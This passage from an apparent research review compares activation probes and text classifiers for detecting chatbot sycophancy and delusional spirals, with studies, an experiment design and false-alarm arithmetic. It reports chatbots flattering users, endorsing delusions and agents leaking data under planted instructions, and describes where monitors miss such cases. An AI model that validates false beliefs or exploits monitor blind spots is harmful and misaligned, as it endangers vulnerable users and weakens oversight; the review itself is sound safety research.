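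Steering gave similar results. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to Qwen3-30B's activations changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The behaviours separated less clearly in Llama-3.1-8B, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

Sycophantic and genuine agreement also differ in whether the answer is true, so the direction may partly track false answers in general, not only sycophantic ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how the direction relates to honesty.

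The researchers also tried a harder benchmark, in which a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give way about a quarter of a turn earlier, while steering along the genuine-agreement direction had almost no effect. This supports their claim that the behaviours are distinct. It doesn't show that a direction learned from arithmetic would work in a conversation, because they built new directions from the benchmark's own labelled replies.

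### Validating feelings or a worldview

Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't study emotional validation or acceptance of the user's framing, which are harder to judge right or wrong. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* gives some evidence on validation. It trained probes to detect a model's assumptions about the user, for example that the user wants emotional support or companionship, then steered the model along the probes' directions. Stronger steering made replies more validating, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 1.00 for those two assumptions, though rank correlations don't measure the size of the increase.

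Steering a model's assumption that the user is right had no consistent effect on how much it validated the user. A model may therefore be able to comfort someone without treating them as correct.

Aquilina and colleagues also distinguished emotional validation from accepting the user's premises. When simulated users had delusions, longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer safety interventions by the model (r = −0.44). When the users were distressed but not deluded, they correlated with slightly more (r = 0.26). Longer runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer interventions in both groups (r of about −0.33), which qualifies the study's finding that failures weren't linked to warmth. For a monitor, accepted premises would be a more specific sign of a delusional spiral than emotional validation.

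### Was the probe reading the persona prompt?

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to play characters whose motive for agreeing was to keep the peace, win approval or avoid conflict. They also ran neutral and anti-sycophantic versions. A language model that read only the replies identified the correct one of the five conditions 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Probes on Gemma's activations separated the three kinds of sycophancy perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

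The comparison is biased towards the probes, so it is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it looks. Gemma's activations reflected the persona instructions, which the text-reading judge was not given, so the probes might only have been detecting those instructions.

Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without persona instructions, 20 for each of the three modes and 20 neutral ones. Newly trained probes still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, or 58 of the 60 non-neutral scenarios. The probe from the original experiment scored only 35% at layer 18 and 45% at layer 22, where guessing would give 33%. After the researchers removed the constant shift in activations that the persona instructions had caused, its accuracy at layer 22 rose to 81.7%. An engineer would need a sample of activations from the new kind of conversation to make the same correction in a live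 monitor.

The check shows that persona instructions aren't the whole explanation, but the probes might have detected the situations instead. Each mode had its own trigger: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of reward or status, or someone likely to become angry. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the situation text could explain the separation. They also took the readings before Gemma replied, so the probes could succeed even if its replies weren't sycophantic. Detecting a vulnerable user could still help a monitor, but a transcript classifier has access to the same words.

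The three modes also shared a strong common direction and differed mainly in weaker ones. This may help explain how one general sycophancy vector, such as Anthropic's, can change several behaviours at once.

### Directions for giving way on facts

Quizzes are a convenient source of sycophancy data because the answers are known. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question and the user replies with something like "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy score is the share of cases in which the model changes its answer.

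The researchers built a difference-in-means direction for an open model, OLMo 3, and report that it steered the model more strongly than an earlier version. It was much less useful for finding sycophancy in the model's training data. Even in replies that a language model had judged sycophantic, the words that most strongly activated the direction resembled those that activated random directions. Automated descriptions of those words were mostly about formatting and text boundaries. Removing 30,000 training examples that activated the direction reduced sycophancy only slightly. There may have been little to find, since the language-model judge considered fewer than 1% of the examples sycophantic.

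The same direction worked well in a training penalty. Fel and colleagues trained the model to prefer one reply in each pair, usually a strong model's over a weak model's, and penalised it when that preference depended on the sycophancy direction. With the best version of the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly all the usual benefits of this training without becoming more sycophantic. A direction can therefore be useful for changing a model even if it gives confusing readings on ordinary text.

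The training also changed the model enough that the original direction became worse at detecting sycophancy, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly fitted probe still detected it perfectly, so a company that updates its chatbot would need to refit its monitor.

Other attempts to find quiz-based directions have had mixed success. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on cases where a model abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that those probes could detect sycophancy in several parts of the model, but that steering worked only in a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. It found no usable direction in the two models it tested.

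Steering can also appear to work when the vector just makes a model more likely to choose the option labelled "Agree", whatever the question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested for this by reversing the order of the options, and compared its sycophancy vector with random vectors of the same strength.

### Role vectors that rival purpose-built ones

Steering a model away from sycophancy may not require a sycophancy vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate with a sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. The first three vectors came from the library that Lu and colleagues released with the Assistant Axis. The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers.

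On average, steering with the three role vectors reduced the log-odds of the answer that matched the user's opinion 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. In Gemma, the sceptic vector reduced agreement by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the purpose-built one. Qwen also assessed all 16 factual claims in a small test correctly when steered with the sceptic or judge vector, so it wasn't merely contradicting everything.

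The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random vectors also made Qwen less agreeable. They reduced its log-odds by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the role vectors' reductions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than that average. The purpose-built vector had the same problem. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the role vectors stood out more clearly.

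A role's name was also an unreliable predictor of its effect. Steering Gemma towards the peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator roles didn't reliably increase agreement. Steering towards two other critical roles, the scientist and the contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen only steering away from them reduced it.

The most important result for a monitor is that the cosine similarity between each role vector and the purpose-built one was below 0.17 in absolute value. Adding one unit of a role vector therefore changes the projection onto the purpose-built vector by less than 0.17, so a monitor that tracks this projection could barely register a change that makes the model noticeably less agreeable. Kelkar and colleagues tested only steering, so their results don't show whether either kind of vector can detect sycophancy in ordinary replies.

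### Transfer across five datasets

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested detection directly, mainly in a small model, Llama 3.2-3B. Their method had four steps:

1. The model answered 12 questions as five sycophantic characters, such as a yes-man and an enabler, and five blunt ones, such as a critic.
2. The researchers averaged its activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters varied most.
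3. They reduced each reply in five other sycophancy datasets to its projections onto those directions, so three "persona coordinates" replaced thousands of activations.
4. They trained a probe on one dataset, tested it on the others, and compared it with a probe trained on the full activations.

Three of the datasets contain advice questions and cover emotional validation, indirect answers and acceptance of the user's framing. The other two cover sycophancy more generally.

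The five datasets fell into two clusters. Probes trained on full activations transferred well within a cluster but poorly to the other one. Persona coordinates improved transfer mainly between clusters, and sometimes made a probe worse on new examples from its own dataset. That loss might be acceptable in a monitor for spirals, since it will be used on conversations unlike its training data.

The evidence is thin. Each training set had 84 to 160 replies, and each test set had 22 to 40. In the smallest test set, with 11 sycophantic replies and 11 others, moving one sycophantic reply from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 11/121, or about 0.09. Mahadik and Skapars also leave open whether the clusters reflect real differences inside the model or the way they built the coordinates. Their probes used averages over completed replies, so the study doesn't show whether the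 method could give a warning before the model replies.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how steering a model affects the people who talk with it, whereas the tests above all measured the model itself. They trained a vector that made Llama-3.1-70B warmer and more personal when added, and more formal when subtracted. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five steering strengths, from −1 to +1. Participants talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

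The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded. On a 100-point scale, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Attachment lasted longer. Participants who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. The researchers found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

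After four weeks, belief that AI is actually conscious was also 4.9 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, although most participants still rejected the idea. The researchers found no such effect in a separate group who had used the model only once. The vector also made the model simulate emotion and claim lived experience, so the trial can't show whether warmth alone would have changed participants' beliefs.

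Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked when the steering was at half strength. A monitor that flagged only the highest projections could therefore miss the conversations in which users were becoming most attached.

Warmth also increased sycophancy. When Kirk and colleagues raised the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Vennemeyer and colleagues used narrow directions to change praise and agreement separately, but a broad change in the model's manner can evidently affect agreement too.

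The trial studied the general population, and ordinary attachment is very different from a delusion. Kirk and colleagues used their vector only to steer the model and didn't test whether its projection would identify a conversation that became intimate without steering.

### From a quiz to a real spiral

Most of the quizzes last only a turn or two, and even the four-week trial involved much less conversation than a delusional spiral can involve. The trial's twenty 10-minute sessions total 3 hours and 20 minutes, while Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT.

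The kind of pressure also differs. In a capitulation quiz, the model gives an answer and the user tells it that it is wrong. The surveyor suggests that his rivers might be a script, and the chatbot offers an alphabet without being contradicted, so it may have no earlier correct answer to abandon. His theory also has no answer key, so an engineer would find it harder to establish that the model "knows" better, which Vennemeyer and colleagues did for arithmetic. Three invented replies illustrate how much less evidence there is as the subject moves away from quizzes.

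If a user writes that 17 + 26 is 33 and the chatbot agrees, the sycophantic-agreement direction should respond. At a suitable layer, it should respond much less if the user writes the correct sum, 43. Vennemeyer and colleagues used very similar data, but they measured completed answers in short exchanges, so it is unclear whether a reading taken before the reply, or after hundreds of messages on other subjects, would be as accurate.

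A user shares an ordinary poem, and the chatbot calls it one of the finest of the decade. The praise direction should respond if it extends from compliments about a person to compliments about their work. It might respond just as strongly to the same words about an excellent poem, because Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. They also had no realistic benchmark for flattery.

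A frightened man with a persecution belief writes that his neighbours are signalling with their porch lights. The chatbot replies that he is right to be afraid, because the pattern is too regular to be chance. The sycophantic-agreement direction might respond, but only if the model represents the claim as false. A validation direction would probably respond too, but it might respond just as strongly to "That sounds frightening", which comforts him without confirming his belief. A probe for whether the reply accepts the user's framing is the best match in principle, but Mahadik and Skapars trained theirs on advice questions.

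None of these studies tested a sycophancy direction on a delusional belief. An engineer could start by writing pairs of equally warm replies to the same frightened user, with only one reply in each pair confirming the belief, and check whether projection onto the direction separates them. Repeating the test at several points in a real chat log would show whether the separation persists through a long conversation.

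## Whether an internal signal can come before a transcript classifier

Even if a direction in the model's activations worked on real chat logs, it would be worth using only if it did something that a classifier reading the same words could not. How much it can add is mathematically limited, because an ideal reader of everything the model has read would gain nothing from also seeing the activations.

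### What activations can add to the text

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states this limit as a short proposition. Let O be everything a text monitor can read at a given moment, A the model's activations at that moment, and Y the event to predict, such as whether the next reply will endorse a delusion. If the model computes A from O by a fixed rule, A = f(O), then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

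The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about Y when O is already known. Knowing O fixes A, so learning A adds nothing. Any rule h(A) that flags a conversation from the activations can therefore be written as a rule h(f(O)) that flags it from the text. In the surveyor's conversation, for example, anyone with the full text and a copy of the model could calculate that the projection had risen from 2.0 to 5.0.

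The argument depends on the transcript classifier receiving all the text that the model received. A saved transcript usually lacks the company's hidden instructions and the chatbot's memory of earlier chats. If that memory included a note about the surveyor's river messages, a probe could respond to the note even though it was missing from the classifier's input. But the company also has the note as text and could give it to the classifier.

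The argument also assumes that the same text always produces the same activations, which is only approximately true on real servers because rounding errors vary with the number format and with how many requests the hardware processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes in three small open models. At the end of the prompt, changing the number format or the number of simultaneous requests reversed 0.076% of the probes' classifications. While the model was writing, the figure rose to 2.8%, mainly because rounding had changed the model's choice of words, so the probes were applied to different text. Where the words matched, at most 0.15% of classifications changed. The probes classified film reviews and spam, so the test doesn't cover conversations of a million words, but rounding looks like a minor problem for a monitor applied to the prompt.

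The ideal reader is the least realistic assumption, because the rule f involves billions of parameters and no classifier trained on a few hundred transcripts will reproduce it. Gao accepts that a probe can therefore beat a particular text classifier, but says this result is not evidence of privileged information inside the model. An internal signal might still flag a spiral sooner because an engineer can read it before the reply exists, because it takes fewer labelled examples to train, or because it takes so little computation that it can run on every turn. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

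### Reading the signal before the reply

Persona vectors can predict the character of a reply from the end of the prompt, so they can give a signal one message earlier than a classifier that waits for the finished reply. But a text classifier can also read the user's message before the chatbot answers, so a fair test has to compare both monitors at the same point in the conversation.

Gao tested whether an activation probe or a text monitor could better predict, before Llama-3.2-3B had written a word, whether it would refuse a request. The text monitor combined word patterns with forecasts from a larger language model that read the same prompt. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe caught 71.9% of the refusals and the text monitor caught 61.3%. The probe also raised fewer false alarms (1.8% against 4.7%). Some of the test requests had appeared in the training data,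 but the probe still did better on the 762 that had not.

This is good evidence that activations can improve a forecast made before the reply. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, though, because developers train models to refuse recognisable kinds of request. Agreement with a false belief seems harder to predict. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes on four models that reason in writing before they answer. At the last token of the prompt, the probes predicted sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 73% to 78% by the sentence in which the model committed to the user's suggestion. In such models, a reading at the end of the prompt may come too early. A reading during the reasoning could still precede the visible answer, but a text classifier could read the reasoning too.

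A warning one message ahead is also a small gain in a spiral that lasts for weeks. The signal would be more valuable if it shifted many turns before the first dangerous reply, as the projection did in Lu and colleagues' two simulated spirals. Text can contain early signs too. *PsychoPass* (2026) studied conversations in which a user tries over several turns to talk a model into misbehaving. Its classifier treats the conversation as a path and measures the path's shape. It predicted which attempts would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61 from the first two turns and 0.70 from all six. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that ignores the path's shape, fell to chance when given only four turns. An AUROC of 0.61 is far too low for an alarm, but the result suggests that a probe should have to beat a text monitor that tracks change over time, not just one that scores each message separately.

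### Learning from few examples

Real spirals are scarce, so a monitor that can learn from a small sample would be useful. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples, and the researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical dialogues and mental health conversations. The probes' AUROC averaged more than 0.91, so what they learned from invented text carried over to other material.

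The probe improved noticeably when as few as 32 labelled examples were added from the setting where it would be used. With enough of them, it outperformed the best language model working from written instructions. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the language models the same extra examples, so the comparison doesn't show that probes make better use of them. When both kinds of monitor were trained on the same synthetic data, the probes needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters and fewer than one with 8 billion. A language model following instructions needs no labelled examples, so it is a strong competitor where data is scarce.

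One activation monitor has come close to the subject of delusional spirals. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, trained a detector for 23 simple elements of a model's behaviour, with 300 short examples of each, and combined the elements into rules. The rule for delusion is

conspiratorial AND (emotionally engaging OR posing as human OR sycophantic)

The rule flags a conversation if the required elements appear anywhere in it. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rule on Mistral-7B with synthetic dialogues of 7 to 18 exchanges. Some dialogues reinforced a delusion, and others were harmless but covered related subjects. The AUROC was 0.99, and the rule flagged about 90% of the delusional dialogues with almost no false alarms.

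When told what to look for, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL from the text alone. But when the researchers mixed the harmful content with ordinary chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the delusional dialogues, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category tested. Real spirals are similarly diluted, since people also ask their chatbots for recipes and help with email. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and a text classifier that scored short stretches of a conversation and kept the highest score might have done better.

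The rule also requires a conspiratorial element, so it might catch a persecution belief but miss a romance or a false mathematical theory, such as the one Allan Brooks developed. Since Rozenfeld and colleagues scored whole dialogues, their results don't show how soon the rule would have flagged a dialogue.

### Checking every turn

The evidence on computation is the strongest of the three. A probe reuses numbers the chatbot's model has already computed, so it adds only a small calculation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a millionth as much computation as language-model monitors of similar accuracy. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' test, the detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B took to produce each token.

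Because a probe costs less to run than a language-model classifier, it can run more often and so flag a warning sign earlier. If a company saves money by running the classifier only once every 20 turns, a sign that appears at a random turn will go unchecked for 9.5 turns on average. A probe that recognises the sign equally well and runs on every turn would flag it that much sooner. This advantage would disappear if the company could afford to run the classifier on every turn.

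Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a classifier that starts as an ordinary linear probe and adds terms for combinations of activations only when the first score is ambiguous. On harmful prompts, it performed about as well as a version that always computes every term, with little more computation than the linear probe alone. The classifier needs no second language model, so a company could apply it to every message.

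All these savings in compute depend on access to the running model. A researcher who replays a saved transcript through an open model has to run the whole computation again, so the probe then takes no less compute than a language-model classifier of the same size.

### Long conversations

A probe that uses little enough compute to run throughout a long conversation must also remain accurate in one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on requests hidden in prompts padded with computer code, some close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99.1% of the hidden requests, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 87.9%.

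Averaging fails because the padding dilutes the signal. If 50 tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 over 1,000 tokens but only 0.0005 over a million. The researchers instead took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest. The resulting probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

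The repaired probe is suited to finding a short harmful passage in a long text, but a spiral may contain no such passage. With a ten-token window, the probe could detect a chatbot's claim to be conscious, yet find nothing in a hundred replies in which the chatbot accepts a little more of the surveyor's theory each time.

The closest test in the Gemini study used synthetic conversations that begin innocently and escalate into requests for an attack. The selected probe missed 26.3% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 13.5%. Flash also raised more false alarms on harmless conversations that looked similar, 19.7% against the probe's 11.5%. A stricter threshold for Flash might have closed part of the gap, so it isn't clear which would do better if their false-alarm rates were equal.

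### Probes against text monitors on other tasks

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports the largest advantage for a probe. The task was to detect when an AI agent, a model that uses software tools on its own, was about to leak data after being talked into it. The table lists this result with the others.

| Task | Source | Caught by probe | Caught by text monitor | False alarms (probe / text) |
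|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | McKenzie and colleagues | 43% | 55% | 1% / 1% |
| Coming refusals | Gao | 71.9% | 61.3% | 1.8% / 4.7% |
| Agents following planted instructions | Gao | 2 of 38 | 2 of 38 | 0% / 2.7% |
| Agents leaking data | *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* | 31 of 38 | 10 of 38 | 5.5% / 4.8% |
| Escalating cyberattack requests | Kramár and colleagues | 73.8% | 86.5% | 11.5% / 19.7% |

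Neither kind of monitor consistently does better, and the results depend heavily on which text monitor the probe is compared with. In the data-leak study, the probe caught more leaks than a language model working without any training examples. It also caught more than a trained text classifier, but that classifier read only the latest message, which gives little context. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe did worse than the language models they compared it with, tried a variety of instructions for each model and reported the best one.

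Their probe also made mistakes that no reader of the text would make. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes could lower its score on dangerous requests. A probe trained on spirals might likewise react to words such as "awakening", regardless of who used them or why.

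McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. Gao's argument implies that an ideal reader of the complete text could detect any state that activations reveal. Nobody has shown whether, in delusional spirals, activations reveal dangerous states that the classifiers companies can build would miss.

### Combining the two

An engineer can use both monitors in a cascade, where a probe scores everything and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the two scores for those cases. The combination was more accurate than either monitor alone for every language model they tried except the strongest, whose accuracy it could match with a fraction of the compute. Adding a language model helped even when that model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

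Kramár and colleagues built a similar cascade, in which a probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. The cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes that detect misuse into public versions of Gemini.

Other combinations did not help. In the data-leak study, an alarm required both monitors to flag the same action. The text monitor missed most leaks at such a strict threshold, so this rule discarded many that the probe had caught. In Gao's test of planted instructions, adding activations to the text monitor did not change its decisions on the harmful cases at the looser of two thresholds. At the stricter one, the combined monitor caught one fewer harmful case than the text monitor alone.

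For early warning, an engineer might raise a flag when either monitor does. The combined monitor would flag as soon as the faster of the two, but it would also raise both sets of false alarms. Bringing the total back down would require stricter thresholds for both monitors, which could cancel the gain in lead time.

When an internal signal screens conversations first, any spiral it scores as clearly harmless never reaches the transcript classifier. The Assistant Axis could give such a score to a conversation in which a user keeps asking for practical help with a delusional project.

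### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure lead time on transcripts of real delusional spirals. Most of what such a study would need already exists.

The recordings are the hardest part to obtain. DelusionEval drew on 12,591 turns of real conversation, but the short windows that Moore and colleagues chose leave out the early, harmless part of each conversation. They could help to train a probe but can't show which monitor flags first. The experiment needs the full logs from the first message onwards, such as those of the 19 people whom Moore and colleagues studied, with the participants' consent. It could then run as follows:

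1. Clinically trained raters read each log in order and mark the turn at which the chatbot first endorses a delusion. The existing codes can direct them to likely places, but those codes contain too many false positives to fix the date by themselves.
2. An engineer feeds the log, one turn at a time, to an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B, for which Lu and colleagues have published the Assistant Axis. After each user message, and again after each recorded reply, the engineer logs the projections onto the axis and a sycophancy direction, along with the score of a trained probe.
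3. Text classifiers receive the same turns and give their scores at the same two points. One should be a small classifier trained on the same examples as the probe. Another should be a strong language model that reads the whole conversation so far.
4. The engineer sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless conversations, say 1%, and then leaves the thresholds alone.
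5. For each spiral, the engineer records the turn at which each monitor first raises a flag and compares it with the other monitors' turns and with the raters' mark.

The probe's training and test logs must come from different people. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising one person's vocabulary.

### Choosing the harmless conversations

The choice of control conversations could determine the result. Every monitor would appear to perform well if the controls were ordinary requests for recipes and code. Conversations that resemble a spiral in one respect but are otherwise harmless are harder controls.

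- Fiction moves the model away from its assistant character on purpose, so it tests whether a low projection means anything more than role-play.
- Grief brings painful disclosures and warm replies, which tests whether a sycophancy or validation direction can distinguish comfort from agreement with a false belief.
- Philosophy, especially about AI consciousness, produces talk of awakening and inner experience from users who hold no delusion.

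Long technical projects belong in the set too, because an amateur's sound theory may look much like Brooks's false one for hundreds of messages.

The control conversations must also be as long as the spirals, because a monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation and because length alone may shift the signal. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

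Thresholds borrowed from another dataset could ruin the comparison. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for risk that builds up over a conversation. With a threshold set on one safety benchmark, the monitor flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a test sample. By Gao's formula, an engineer would need at least 299 independent control conversations to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 1%.

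### Reading the lead times

Suppose the monitors flag three spirals at these turns:

| Spiral | Internal signal | Text classifier | Lead of internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | 12 turns |
| B | 65 | 60 | −5 turns |
| C | Never | 90 | None |

Averaging the two available leads puts the internal signal 3.5 turns ahead, but leaves out spiral C, which the signal missed. A better summary would be the share of all spirals that each monitor had flagged by the raters' mark, and by 10, 50 and 100 turns before it. Elapsed time matters as well as turns, since 12 turns could take ten minutes or a week.

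Data from nineteen people would give only a rough answer. If each person contributes one spiral and the two monitors are equally fast, each monitor has an even chance of flagging first. One monitor would have to flag first in at least 15 of the 19 spirals to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level (14 gives a two-sided p of 0.06), so the comparison could easily miss a modest but useful lead.

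Which classifiers the probe beat, and at which reading, would also help to separate the three claims. If the probe beat the small text classifier but not the strong language model, its advantage would be that it learns more from a few examples or costs less to run. If it led only at the reading taken before the reply, its advantage would be timing. A lead over every text classifier at both readings would be the most interesting result, though by Gao's argument a better text classifier might still remove that lead.

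### The wrong model's state

In this replay, Llama reads replies written by another model, usually GPT-4o. Llama's activations show how it processes that flattery, but GPT-4o may have been in a quite different state when writing it. If Llama would never have proposed an alphabet for the surveyor's rivers, its activations could represent the recorded proposal as out of character, or as part of a role it now has to continue. A probe trained on Llama's own replies might misread either representation.

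Replaying a GPT-4o transcript through Llama in effect makes the probe another transcript classifier. If the probe beat the existing classifier, that would show that Llama's activations help detect spirals, but not that GPT-4o's would have given an earlier warning. If it did worse, GPT-4o's activations might still have contained a clearer signal.

An engineer could estimate how much this mismatch matters by having Llama write its own answer to each recorded user message, as DelusionEval does, and logging the projection while it writes. If the signal behaves the same way in Llama's own delusional answers as in the recorded ones, the mismatch is probably small. Some of it would remain, because the other model would still have written every earlier reply in the history. To remove it completely, the company would have to run the test on the original model, with the hidden instructions and memory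 it had at the time.

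## False alarms, rare cases and what should follow a flag

Delusional spirals are rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, so even an accurate monitor of text or activations will flag many users who aren't in one. A company therefore needs a response that makes sense when most flags are wrong.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

The best prevalence figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In an initial analysis, the company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be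 added.

This September, NPR (2026) still used OpenAI's 2025 data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI has not published newer figures. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates have not changed, 0.07% of users would be about 630,000 people a week and 0.15% about 1.35 million.

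None of these figures measures delusional spirals. The 0.07% would include a man who was already psychotic and received sensible replies, but it would probably miss the surveyor in his second week, when he was only excited about his maps. The estimates also depend heavily on the detector. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, those mistakes would make up most of the 0.07%. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could have a large effect on estimates of such rare events, and that its own estimates might change materially.

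Hospital records give a lower figure. The 28 Vanderbilt patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis were 0.013% of everyone in the records searched. This measures something different from OpenAI's estimates, although Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges" with them. The hospital figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in one week and its 0.01% is a share of messages. The hospital figure is also likely to be too low, because a clinician who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to write down.

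### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a million users

Suppose a monitor checks a million users, catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With the 0.07% estimate:

- Real cases: 1,000,000 × 0.0007 = 700
- True flags: 700 × 0.80 = 560
- False flags: 999,300 × 0.01 = 9,993

Only 560 of the 10,553 flags are correct, about 5%, and the monitor misses 140 people it should have flagged. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

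| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 560 | 9,993 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 560 | 999 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 560 | 100 | 85% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.056% for half the flags to be right. The table also overstates the monitor's performance, because a stricter threshold would in practice catch fewer real cases than the 80% assumed throughout.

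At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor covering 900 million users would raise about 9.5 million flags a week. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would require nearly 40,000 full-time staff. Human review is practical only if automated systems first discard almost all the false flags.

### Per turn, per conversation or per year

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-turn conversation is

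1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64.2%

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of turns. In a conversation of 1,000 turns, it could wrongly flag only about 0.001% of them.

The false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since whatever triggers one in a message of a ghost story will probably trigger another in the next message. Gao points out that without independence, the rate per turn only sets limits on the rate per conversation. In this example, the rate per conversation could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, so an engineer has to measure it on whole conversations.

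A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users each week would flag about 41% of them at least once in a year if its errors were independent from week to week. More realistically, it would flag fewer people, but the same ones repeatedly. If 2% of users write dark fiction and the monitor wrongly flags a quarter of them, along with 0.5% of everyone else, its overall rate is still only about 1%, so a company that looked only at the average would miss the much higher rate among these writers.

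### A good AUROC with no detections

A monitor with a high AUROC may still catch nothing at such strict thresholds. For example, it might score 92 of 100 harmless conversations below all ten spirals and the other eight above them. Its AUROC would be 0.92, because a spiral outscores a harmless conversation in 92% of the possible pairs. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms would have to be higher than three of those eight harmless scores, and therefore higher than every spiral's score, so the monitor would catch no spirals.

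Gao found a real example in an audit of software agents rather than distressed users. An agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B read tool results that contained planted instructions, and probes predicted whether it would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

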